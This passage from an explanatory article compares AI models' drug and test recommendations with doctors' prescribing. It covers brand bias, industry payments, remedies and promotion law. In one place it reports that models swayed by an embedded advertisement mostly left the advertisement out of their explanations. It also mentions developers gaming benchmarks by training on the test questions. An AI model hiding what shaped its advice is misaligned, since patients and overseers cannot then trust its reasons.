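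The comparison has other weaknesses. If doctors ordered tests without recording them in the note, $97 is too low and the gap is exaggerated. But MTSamples is public, so the models may have been trained on some of these notes, including the doctors' plans. That would have made the models' answers more like the doctors' and the gap smaller than it would be for new patients. Medicare also pays less than most private insurers, so the dollar amounts would be different for many working-age patients.

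Some of the extra care was probably worthwhile. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the doctor had omitted. But an unnecessary test can turn up a harmless abnormality, which leads to more tests and worry. The researchers priced plans that nobody carried out, so they couldn't measure whether the patients would have been healthier.

Instructions to save money made the models' plans much cheaper. Makarova reports that with the most frugal prompt, the plans cost 1.4 times as much as the doctors', or about $136. That would remove roughly four-fifths of the excess. The saving would be a clear improvement only if the models dropped the standard panels and kept the tests that the doctors had missed.

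Models' decisions can sometimes cost less than doctors'. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a diagnostic system from Microsoft that spent 19.1% less per case than doctors did. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Microsoft had also designed its system to take the price of a test into account, and the task was to diagnose difficult cases, in which doctors order many tests too. In the *NEJM AI* study, by contrast, the doctors usually thought that no test was needed, and the models added the most tests in those cases.

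Aran says that such systems offer "suggestions, not plans of care", and that the clinician must decide what a patient needs. How much of the excess reaches patients therefore depends on how often clinicians reject the suggestions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes two outpatient clinics in Nigeria where health workers drafted a care plan, received a model's feedback and could then revise the plan or leave it alone. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. The study wasn't about brands, and many of the changes may have been improvements, but it suggests that a model's tendencies can affect real prescriptions even when a person makes the final decision.

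### Payments, meals and sales visits

Doctors' openness to promotion is easier to study in the United States than in most countries. Since 2013, a federal programme called Open Payments has required drug and medical device makers to report what they give to doctors, and researchers can match those reports with Medicare's prescription records.

Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*, compared industry payments with prescribing for 725,169 prescribers and found that 47.1% had received a payment in 2013. The median was $138 for the year, but a small number of very large payments raised the mean to $1,750. In the 12 specialties they examined, prescribing costs tended to rise with the amount received.

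Small gifts to prescribers were associated with higher prescription costs in Washington, DC. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* compared prescribers who took gifts worth less than $500 a year with those who took none. The average prescription cost $114 in the first group, about a third more than the $85 in the second. Prescribers who received gifts also wrote two more prescriptions per patient and prescribed brand-name drugs more often.

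Another study comes closer to the question in the Osaka audit, because it includes an expensive version and an ordinary version of the same ingredient. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* sorted drugs into groups of three, each with a costly drug of uncertain benefit, an alternative brand and an alternative generic. One group consisted of drugs that lower cholesterol:

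| Drug | Doctors who prescribed it in 2014 | Share who had received an industry payment |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-release lovastatin | 81 | 58.0% |
| Rosuvastatin (then a brand only) | 125,058 | 48.1% |
| Ordinary lovastatin | 96,189 | 44.3% |

The first row alone would be weak evidence, because with only 81 doctors, chance could easily move the share by ten percentage points in either direction. But the other groups had a similar pattern. Across all of them, 58% to 63% of the doctors who prescribed the drugs of uncertain benefit had received a payment, compared with 39% to 51% of those who prescribed the generics. The table also shows that few doctors chose the drugs of uncertain benefit. Over a thousand times as many prescribed ordinary lovastatin as the extended-release version, so promotion had persuaded very few doctors to choose it.

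Systematic reviews, which gather every study that meets fixed criteria, mostly find the same association. In *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, 15 of 19 studies linked promotion to more inappropriate prescribing, lower quality or higher costs. None of the 19 examined patient outcomes. A first visit from a sales representative was associated with 2.39 times the odds of prescribing.

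The results also depend on the kind of promotion, as Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues (2010) found in *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost*. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* reports no significant link between attending company lunches or dinners and asking a hospital to add the company's drug to its approved list, but doctors whom companies had paid to attend symposia or do research made such requests more often. Other studies have found that doctors who accept meals prescribe more of the sponsor's drugs. The findings on meals are compatible, because a formal request to a hospital is rare and public, while a doctor can write a slightly different prescription many times a week without anyone noticing.

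### Whether the payments change prescribing

All these associations may partly arise because company representatives seek out doctors who already prescribe a lot of expensive drugs, since the company has more to gain from lunch with them. The rise in costs with the size of the payment doesn't prove influence either, because a company would spend the most on the doctors who bring it the most sales.

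The Washington study accepts that this is possible but argues that it makes no difference to the result, because gifts would still help maintain prescribing that benefits the industry. That doesn't follow, because if companies merely reward doctors who would have prescribed the brand anyway, banning gifts would save the companies money and leave prescriptions unchanged.

For long-acting insulin, the estimated link between industry payments and prescribing depends heavily on the method. These insulins cost more than older insulins and diabetes tablets, which are reasonable alternatives for some patients. *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* matched doctors who had received payments with similar doctors who had not. In the following year, the paid doctors averaged 57.8 more insurance claims for these insulins than the unpaid doctors. But when the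 researchers compared the change in each doctor's claims over the year, the paid doctors' average increase was only 2.4 claims larger.

Nearly all of the difference therefore existed already. Companies may have chosen to pay doctors who already prescribed a lot of insulin, in which case 2.4 is the better estimate of a payment's effect. Or many of the same doctors may also have been paid in earlier years, and those payments gradually built up the difference. The two numbers aren't enough to show which explanation is right, but they are a good reason to distrust any study that reports only the first kind.

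Comparing the same doctors before and after a promotion avoids part of the problem. The review of sales representatives describes doctors who attended a symposium at a drug company's expense and then prescribed two of the company's drugs about three times as often as before. They insisted that the trip had made no difference. Some of the rise could have come from an interest in the drugs that led them to accept the invitation, but a threefold increase is hard to explain that way. Their denials resemble the models' explanations in the Mount Sinai experiment, most of which left out the advertisement.

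Promotion seems very likely to change what some doctors prescribe, but its average effect could be much smaller than the raw differences in prescribing. The evidence on cause is better for AI models, but it comes from a less realistic situation.

In the Mount Sinai experiment, one advertisement raised the share of answers choosing a drug from 35% to 47.6%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7. A first sales visit, which multiplies the odds by 2.39, would raise that share from 35% to 56%. On this rough comparison, doctors seem, if anything, easier to influence, but their figure may include doctors whom the company chose because they were already interested. A sales visit also lasts longer than a paragraph of advertising and can affect months of prescriptions. The numbers come from sources too different to rank doctors against models, and the models themselves varied widely.

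Promotion also reaches doctors unevenly. More than half of the prescribers in Perlis and Perlis's data received nothing in 2013, and each of the others had a separate history of lunches and visits. A patient who doubts one doctor's choice can ask a second doctor who has never met the company's representative. But everyone who uses the same chatbot model gets advice with the same slant, and the Osaka audit suggests that a second model would often recommend the same brand.

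### Patients who choose the brand

Patients themselves sometimes want the more expensive brand-name drug. In Japan, Murata, Momo and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide cross-sectional survey for preferred brand-named oral anticancer drugs using prescription data*, studied 17,746 patients of a large pharmacy chain who took oral cancer drugs between April 2019 and March 2021. All the drugs had generic versions, but 26.4% of the patients chose the brand.

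The share varied widely around the average. It was 73.5% for imatinib, which treats a form of leukaemia, and 62.8% for gefitinib, a lung cancer drug. Both are targeted drugs, which act on a particular molecule that the cancer depends on. The choice also varied with the patient's age and sex and with the type of clinic or hospital that issued the prescription.

The 26.4% is a poor estimate of how many people would pay for a brand-name blood-pressure tablet themselves. Cancer is an unusual case, because a patient whose leukaemia is under control has an understandable reason to avoid any change, even to an equivalent product. Japan also caps what patients pay for treatment each month, so someone on a very expensive drug might have saved little or nothing by choosing the generic. And the study ended before Japan introduced its extra charge for certain older brands.

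It does show that a preference for brands isn't unique to AI. But nearly three-quarters of these patients took the generic, even though they had a serious illness and little financial reason to switch. A model that put the brand first for almost everyone would have suited the people who took imatinib much better than the group as a whole. The patients were also at a pharmacy, where they could see that the generic was an option, while someone who reads only a brand name in a chatbot's answer may not know that they have a choice.

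### Actual prescribing as a standard

In the Osaka audit, the models' recommendations matched doctors' prescriptions only 29.7% of the time. The low agreement is evidence of poor recommendations only if doctors' prescriptions are a good standard, and the payment studies are one reason to doubt that they are.

Suppose two drugs work equally well for a condition. Drug A costs $300 and is heavily promoted by a sales force, and doctors prescribe it to 60 of every 100 patients. The other 40 get drug B, which costs $15. A model that always recommends A will agree with doctors 60% of the time, and one that always recommends B will agree only 40% of the time, so the first model scores higher because the sales force influenced the doctors.

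Insurance coverage can distort the standard in the same way. When Medicare drug plans favoured the brand Copaxone over its generic, a doctor who prescribed Copaxone may have been avoiding a dispute with the patient's insurer. Habit can also distort it. A doctor who learned to write "Procardia XL" before its generics arrived has little reason to stop, since the pharmacist will usually dispense a generic anyway.

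It's hard to find a better standard than doctors' decisions for choices between treatments. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports the view of Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, that there is rarely one right decision in medicine because doctors have to weigh cost against what is best for the patient. He argues that a machine designed to give everyone the best possible care would lead society towards bankruptcy, while one that put cost-effectiveness first would soon revive talk of "death panels".

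That dilemma mostly disappears when the products are equivalent, because the patient normally loses nothing by taking the cheaper one. Researchers can therefore count how often a model names the cheapest equivalent product, without comparing its choices with doctors'.

The objection about promotion is also weaker for the audit than for insulin, because companies usually promote a drug less once generics arrive, and most patients then get a cheap generic. Low agreement with doctors is therefore a bad sign for the models, though mainly because it reflects differences in price.

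Comparing the models with doctors could still make the models look worse than they are. Several companies may sell the same generic at nearly the same price, and the most prescribed version can depend on which company supplies the big pharmacy chains. A model that named another company's version would count as disagreeing with doctors, even though the patient would get an equivalent tablet.

A direct comparison would give doctors and models the same patient and the same set of equivalent products, which neither the *NEJM AI* study nor the payment studies did. Because the wording would matter a great deal, researchers could ask half the doctors to name a nifedipine product for the patient and the other half to write a prescription, and do the same with the models. If doctors named Procardia XL but wrote "nifedipine" on the prescription, while the models gave the brand both times, the problem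 would be specific to the models. If the models also switched to "nifedipine" when they wrote a prescription, much of the apparent difference between doctors and models would come from how the question was worded.

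## Tests of remedies

The Osaka researchers tried the simplest remedy, telling the models to prioritise cheaper or generic products. Wanjek reports that the models "shifted their recommendations somewhat" but still mostly recommended a limited set of products.

A model that always chose the cheapest product would be just as concentrated, so continued concentration isn't necessarily a failure. Suppose a model puts a brand first in 110 of the 123 pairings without the instruction and in 60 with it. If nearly every patient within a pairing still gets the same answer, concentration would be about 97% both times, even though the second set of recommendations would cost far less. Better measures of success are the share of first choices that go to brands and the total cost. The word "somewhat" suggests that many brands stayed in first place.

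One likely reason is that an instruction adds no information. A model that doesn't know the prices can't reliably pick the cheapest product, and one that has seen few generics described individually knows few alternatives to the brand. A frugal prompt worked much better in the *NEJM AI* study, where it removed about four-fifths of the care plans' excess cost. But a model can leave a blood test out of a plan without having to name a replacement.

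An instruction to save money also helps only the users who think to include it. Someone who doesn't know that Procardia XL has a generic is unlikely to ask for one. A chatbot company could solve that by putting the instruction in its system prompt, where it would apply to every user.

### What a user can ask for

A more specific question should work better than a general request to save money. Someone whose doctor has suggested Procardia XL could ask:

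> What is the active ingredient of Procardia XL 30 mg, which generics does the FDA rate as equivalent to it, and what would a month's supply of each cost without insurance?

The model should identify the ingredient correctly, because models match brand and generic names well. The equivalents are harder to list, since the answer should include only extended-release tablets with the code AB2. The price is the least reliable part. Without a search tool or a price list, the model can only repeat or guess at figures from old text, and even a current price may be wrong for a nearby pharmacy.

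A pharmacist can then check the equivalence code, find out what the patient's insurer charges, and look for allergies or other medicines that rule a product out. Models can help with some of this work. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested a model on patients of Britain's National Health Service. It flagged every patient who had a problem and about 17% of those who didn't. But it correctly identified all the problems and what to do about them in only 46.9% of patients. On these figures, a model is useful for deciding whose medicines need a closer look, but a pharmacist still has to review them.

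Asking only for the cheapest product can also lead to worse treatment. Nifedipine comes in ordinary capsules and extended-release tablets, and doctors avoid the capsules for high blood pressure because they can make it fall suddenly. If the capsules cost less, a model that selected by ingredient and price alone would recommend the wrong product.

### Connecting a model to a drug list

Some of the products that the models recommended in the audit were no longer on sale, as Pace reports, and no instruction can reliably fix that. The researchers suggest combining AI systems with trusted sources of drug information and human oversight. For the nifedipine question, the software could work like this:

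1. It matches the user's words to an ingredient, form and strength. "Procardia XL 30" becomes nifedipine, extended-release tablet, 30 mg.
2. It looks up the approved products that fit this description in the Orange Book and removes the discontinued ones.
3. It keeps only those with the same equivalence code as Procardia XL.
4. It adds prices. The US government publishes average pharmacy acquisition costs under each product's national drug code, while the Orange Book uses application numbers, so the software needs another FDA table to connect the two.
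5. It gives the remaining rows to the model, in an order that the developers have chosen, and the model writes the answer.

The third step is easy to leave out. In this invented example, the software has looked up five products:

| Product | Equivalence code | Still sold | Pharmacy's cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procardia XL | AB2 | Yes | $300 |
| Company A's generic | AB2 | Yes | $15 |
| Company B's generic | AB2 | Yes | $18 |
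| Company C's generic | AB1 | Yes | $12 |
| Company D's generic | AB2 | No | None |

The right answer is company A's tablet. Sorting by price alone would put company C's tablet first, but that tablet is equivalent to Adalat CC, not Procardia XL.

A model working from memory would probably miss some of these rows. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 to list every form and strength of 290 drugs available in the United States. Its list was completely correct for 138 of them, or 47.6% (the paper's abstract gives 49%). On average, it left out 1.23 versions of each drug and invented 1.14. It averaged 0.79 errors for drugs with fewer than five versions and 6.08 for those with more than ten.

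GPT-4o was already old by 2026, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The pattern is more likely to last than the exact figures, because any model has more details to confuse when a drug has many versions. The experiment also counted forms and strengths, and a full product list would add a manufacturer for each.

Web search is easier to add than a database, but it had mixed results in the same study. Henry and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether any two medicines interacted in each of 83 lists of three to six. They asked about each list five times from memory and five times with a single web search. Search raised the average share of correct answers from 54.7% to 69.2%. But for lists with no interaction, the median fell from 100% to 40%, or from five correct answers out of five to two.

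The study doesn't explain the drop. Web pages that mention two drugs may often be warnings about taking them together, so a search could make a harmless combination look dangerous. The researchers also used a separate search version of GPT-4o, so some of the difference could come from the model rather than the search.

Search may also be the wrong way to correct a preference for brands, because the products favoured in the audit were already the most visible on Google. A table of every approved product doesn't have this weakness.

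Another option is to have the model answer from documents about medicines. *Open-Source Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for Retrieving Accurate Medication Insights from Formularies* (2025) describes a system for African health workers that connects GPT-4o to formularies, which are reference lists of medicines. The system stores passages from them as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the model answers from those passages. Some versions of its instructions forbid speculation and unverified sources. This method suits questions about side effects better than questions about price, because passages about the 30 mg and 60 mg tablets mean almost the same thing and so have similar embeddings. For prices, software should look up the exact row in a table.

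Adding documents does not guarantee a better answer, either. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 health professionals took part in a blinded comparison of model-written patient instructions. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, had a median score of 79.9 with access to patient leaflets and 66.5 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. ChatGPT-4.0 scored 88.4 without the leaflets, so the choice of model may have mattered at least as much as the documents.

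Specialised tools also make mistakes with medicines. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, gave wrong doses for a heart drug, including a dangerously high one. Asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that didn't apply to the question. Jessica Bergsbaken, who led the study, advises using such tools "in tandem with other resources". These examples don't show how often the tool makes mistakes.

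Doximity, which runs a professional network for US doctors, tries to prevent such errors by keeping the model from generating certain facts. The company says its chatbot's doses and clinical scores come from "validated tools rather than generated from model memory". The same design would work for prices and equivalence codes.

Doximity's own tests are weaker evidence than the design. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Doximity found its new dose-checking tool more accurate than general-purpose models. Doximity sells to hospitals, and *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes reliability as a major part of how it competes. A company testing its own product can choose questions the product handles well, even without meaning to. The test was also about doses, and a tool can get every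 dose right while always naming the brand-name drug.

None of these experiments measured whether a drug list makes a model recommend fewer brand-name drugs. The main argument for a list is that software can sort equivalent products by price regardless of which name the model is most likely to produce. The main objection is that even an accurate list can give the wrong price for the patient, because the cheapest product for the pharmacy may not be the cheapest under a particular insurance plan, and insurers' rebates are mostly secret.

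### Answering by ingredient name

A chatbot could also avoid choosing a brand by recommending "nifedipine extended-release 30 mg" and letting the pharmacist pick the product. Doctors in England write most prescriptions in a similar way. This approach would need no price data and would remove most of the opportunity for a model to favour one company.

Models may be slightly less reliable when they have to use a different name for a drug. John Snow Labs' *Ensuring Precision of LLMs in Medical Domain* reports that GPT-4o can make errors when brand names replace ingredient names or vice versa. John Snow Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells medical AI software and used its own testing tool, but the finding agrees with the small drop in exam scores that Gallifant and colleagues found. Developers could reduce the risk by letting the model answer with whichever name it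 handles best, then having ordinary software convert it using a lookup table.

A chatbot that replaces brand names with ingredient names must also state the drug's form, which a brand name such as Procardia XL identifies. When Henry and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write prescription instructions for 38 drugs, six of the instructions contained errors about the drug. For example, GPT-4o told patients to take ordinary diltiazem, a heart drug, twice a day. That schedule is right for a 12-hour extended-release version, but the ordinary tablets need four doses a day.

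Even naming the form doesn't fully identify a nifedipine tablet, because "extended-release" describes both the AB1 and the AB2 tablets. A new patient can start on either, but a patient who already takes one needs an answer that specifies which. Certain epilepsy drugs, such as phenytoin, call for more caution. The UK medicines regulator advises doctors to keep patients with epilepsy on the same manufacturer's version of these drugs, because small differences between products could bring back seizures.

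Patients may also not recognise the ingredient's name. Someone with a box of Advil at home who reads "take ibuprofen" could buy a box of ibuprofen and take both, doubling the dose. Putting the brand in brackets after the ingredient would prevent this, but it would also give the brand some free publicity.

### Auditing product choice before release

Developers already test new models for dangerous answers before releasing them, and they could test which drugs the models recommend at the same time. Ueda told Wanjek's publication that healthcare AI needs evaluation for "biases in product selection" and for how it handles cost and regulatory information. A routine audit could measure how often a model puts a brand first, how often it names the cheapest equivalent, and how often it recommends something that is no longer sold. Comparing the results with the previous version's would show whether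 a change in training had made the recommendations worse.

Such an audit would need far fewer patients per drug than the Osaka study. With 500 ingredients and 20 patients each, it would take 10,000 questions per model instead of 177,000, and its results would better represent medicines in general.

Existing tests can miss the problem entirely. *FDARxBench* (2026), a set of questions built from FDA drug labels, sorts its factual questions into nine topics, such as dosage, side effects and drug interactions, but none covers price or the choice between equivalent products. NOHARM, a test by researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network, measures harm to patients. According to Fortune (2026), it tested each model on 1,100 real cases, and 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions of something the patient needed. A model that recommended a $300 brand in place of its $15 generic would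 presumably pass, because the patient would get the right treatment.

NOHARM also shows how companies can fight over the results of an audit. Doximity's chatbot came first, and Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of its competitor OpenEvidence, disputed the score and objected to letting "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. His concern is reasonable, even though he has an obvious interest in the ranking. If developers can see the questions and try again, the score may improve only because they trained the model on those questions. An auditor could keep the list of ingredients secret and change it each time.

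Deciding what counts as a good answer is harder. If the audit rewarded models only for choosing the cheapest product, developers would have a reason to train them to recommend it to everyone, including a patient who is allergic to a dye in the generic. The test should therefore include some patients who need the brand or a particular manufacturer's version, and penalise models that fail to identify them.

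### Separating and disclosing promotion

Readers can see from the label on an advertisement that a company paid for the text, but the label didn't stop the text from affecting the models in the Mount Sinai experiment that Shryock describes. To protect the answer, the software has to keep advertisements out of everything the model receives, including earlier parts of the conversation.

An outside auditor could check this by asking the same medical questions many times with advertising switched on and off. If the separation works, the advertised drugs should appear equally often in both sets of answers, apart from chance. This test would be cheap and more convincing than a company's promise.

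Disclosure is still worthwhile where a company can't or won't separate the two, because it gives the reader a reason to ask for a second opinion. But it puts the burden of judging the advice on the person who knows least about the drugs. Neither measure would affect a preference for brands that a model learned in training, because there would be no advertisement to remove or disclose.

### Drug promotion law

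Whether laws on drug promotion apply depends mostly on who is promoting a drug and why. In the United States, the FDA's advertising rules apply to companies that make, pack or distribute the drug. If the maker of Procardia XL paid a chatbot company to recommend it, the FDA could treat the recommendation as the maker's advertising, which must not be misleading and must mention the main risks. The rules don't seem to cover a chatbot company that has no connection with the maker and whose model names Procardia XL only because of its training.

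It is also a crime in the United States to pay someone to recommend a product that Medicare or another federal health programme will pay for. The US Department of Justice said in 2020 that the medical records company Practice Fusion had agreed to pay $145 million and admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid company. In return, Practice Fusion had used its software to influence what doctors prescribed. A company that took money to have its chatbot recommend a drug to doctors would raise much the same issue.

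American rules are stricter about a drug's use than about its price. Lopez-Martinez (2024), in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, explains that doctors may prescribe a drug for a use the FDA hasn't approved (off-label use), but companies may not market it for that use. Lopez-Martinez adds that the FDA distinguishes between communicating about off-label uses and promoting them, and that it isn't clear which rules will apply to generative AI.

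Lopez-Martinez, who works at Amazon, also built software to catch off-label recommendations. It finds the drugs and diseases in a model's answer, compares them with the FDA's database of labels, and flags recommendations for unapproved uses. In a test with 14,300 artificial questions about 35 drugs, it flagged 15.4% of the answers from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. People checked 2,000 answers and found that about 86% of the software's flags were right and that it caught about 80% of the off-label recommendations.

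This kind of filter would not have flagged the main result of the Osaka audit. High blood pressure is an approved use of Procardia XL, so recommending the drug to someone with that condition is on-label, regardless of its price. A strict filter could even make the preference for brands worse. According to the paper, up to a fifth of prescriptions are off-label, and makers of generics may lack the money to seek approval for a new use. A chatbot that could mention only approved uses might therefore have to recommend an expensive new drug approved for a condition instead of a cheap old one that doctors commonly use for it.

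European Union law is stricter about paid recommendations and may reach some unpaid ones. A 2001 directive bans advertising prescription medicines to the public, so a drug company could not lawfully pay for a chatbot to recommend one to patients. The directive defines advertising by its purpose, and the definition includes any inducement designed to promote the prescription, sale or use of a medicine. In the 2009 Damgaard case, about a Danish journalist who had written about a rosehip powder, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information from someone wholly independent of the manufacturer can still be advertising. It left the national court to decide whether the journalist's articles were designed to promote the product.

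A chatbot company could argue that it never designed its model to promote Procardia XL and that the name dominates the training text. That argument might be less persuasive if the company already knew from an audit how strongly its model favoured the brand. But a company that has taken no money and has no stake in which nifedipine a patient buys would still be an unusual target for a law against advertising. Stricter enforcement of the rules on paid recommendations would therefore do little to change the preference found in the audit, unless someone had paid for it.
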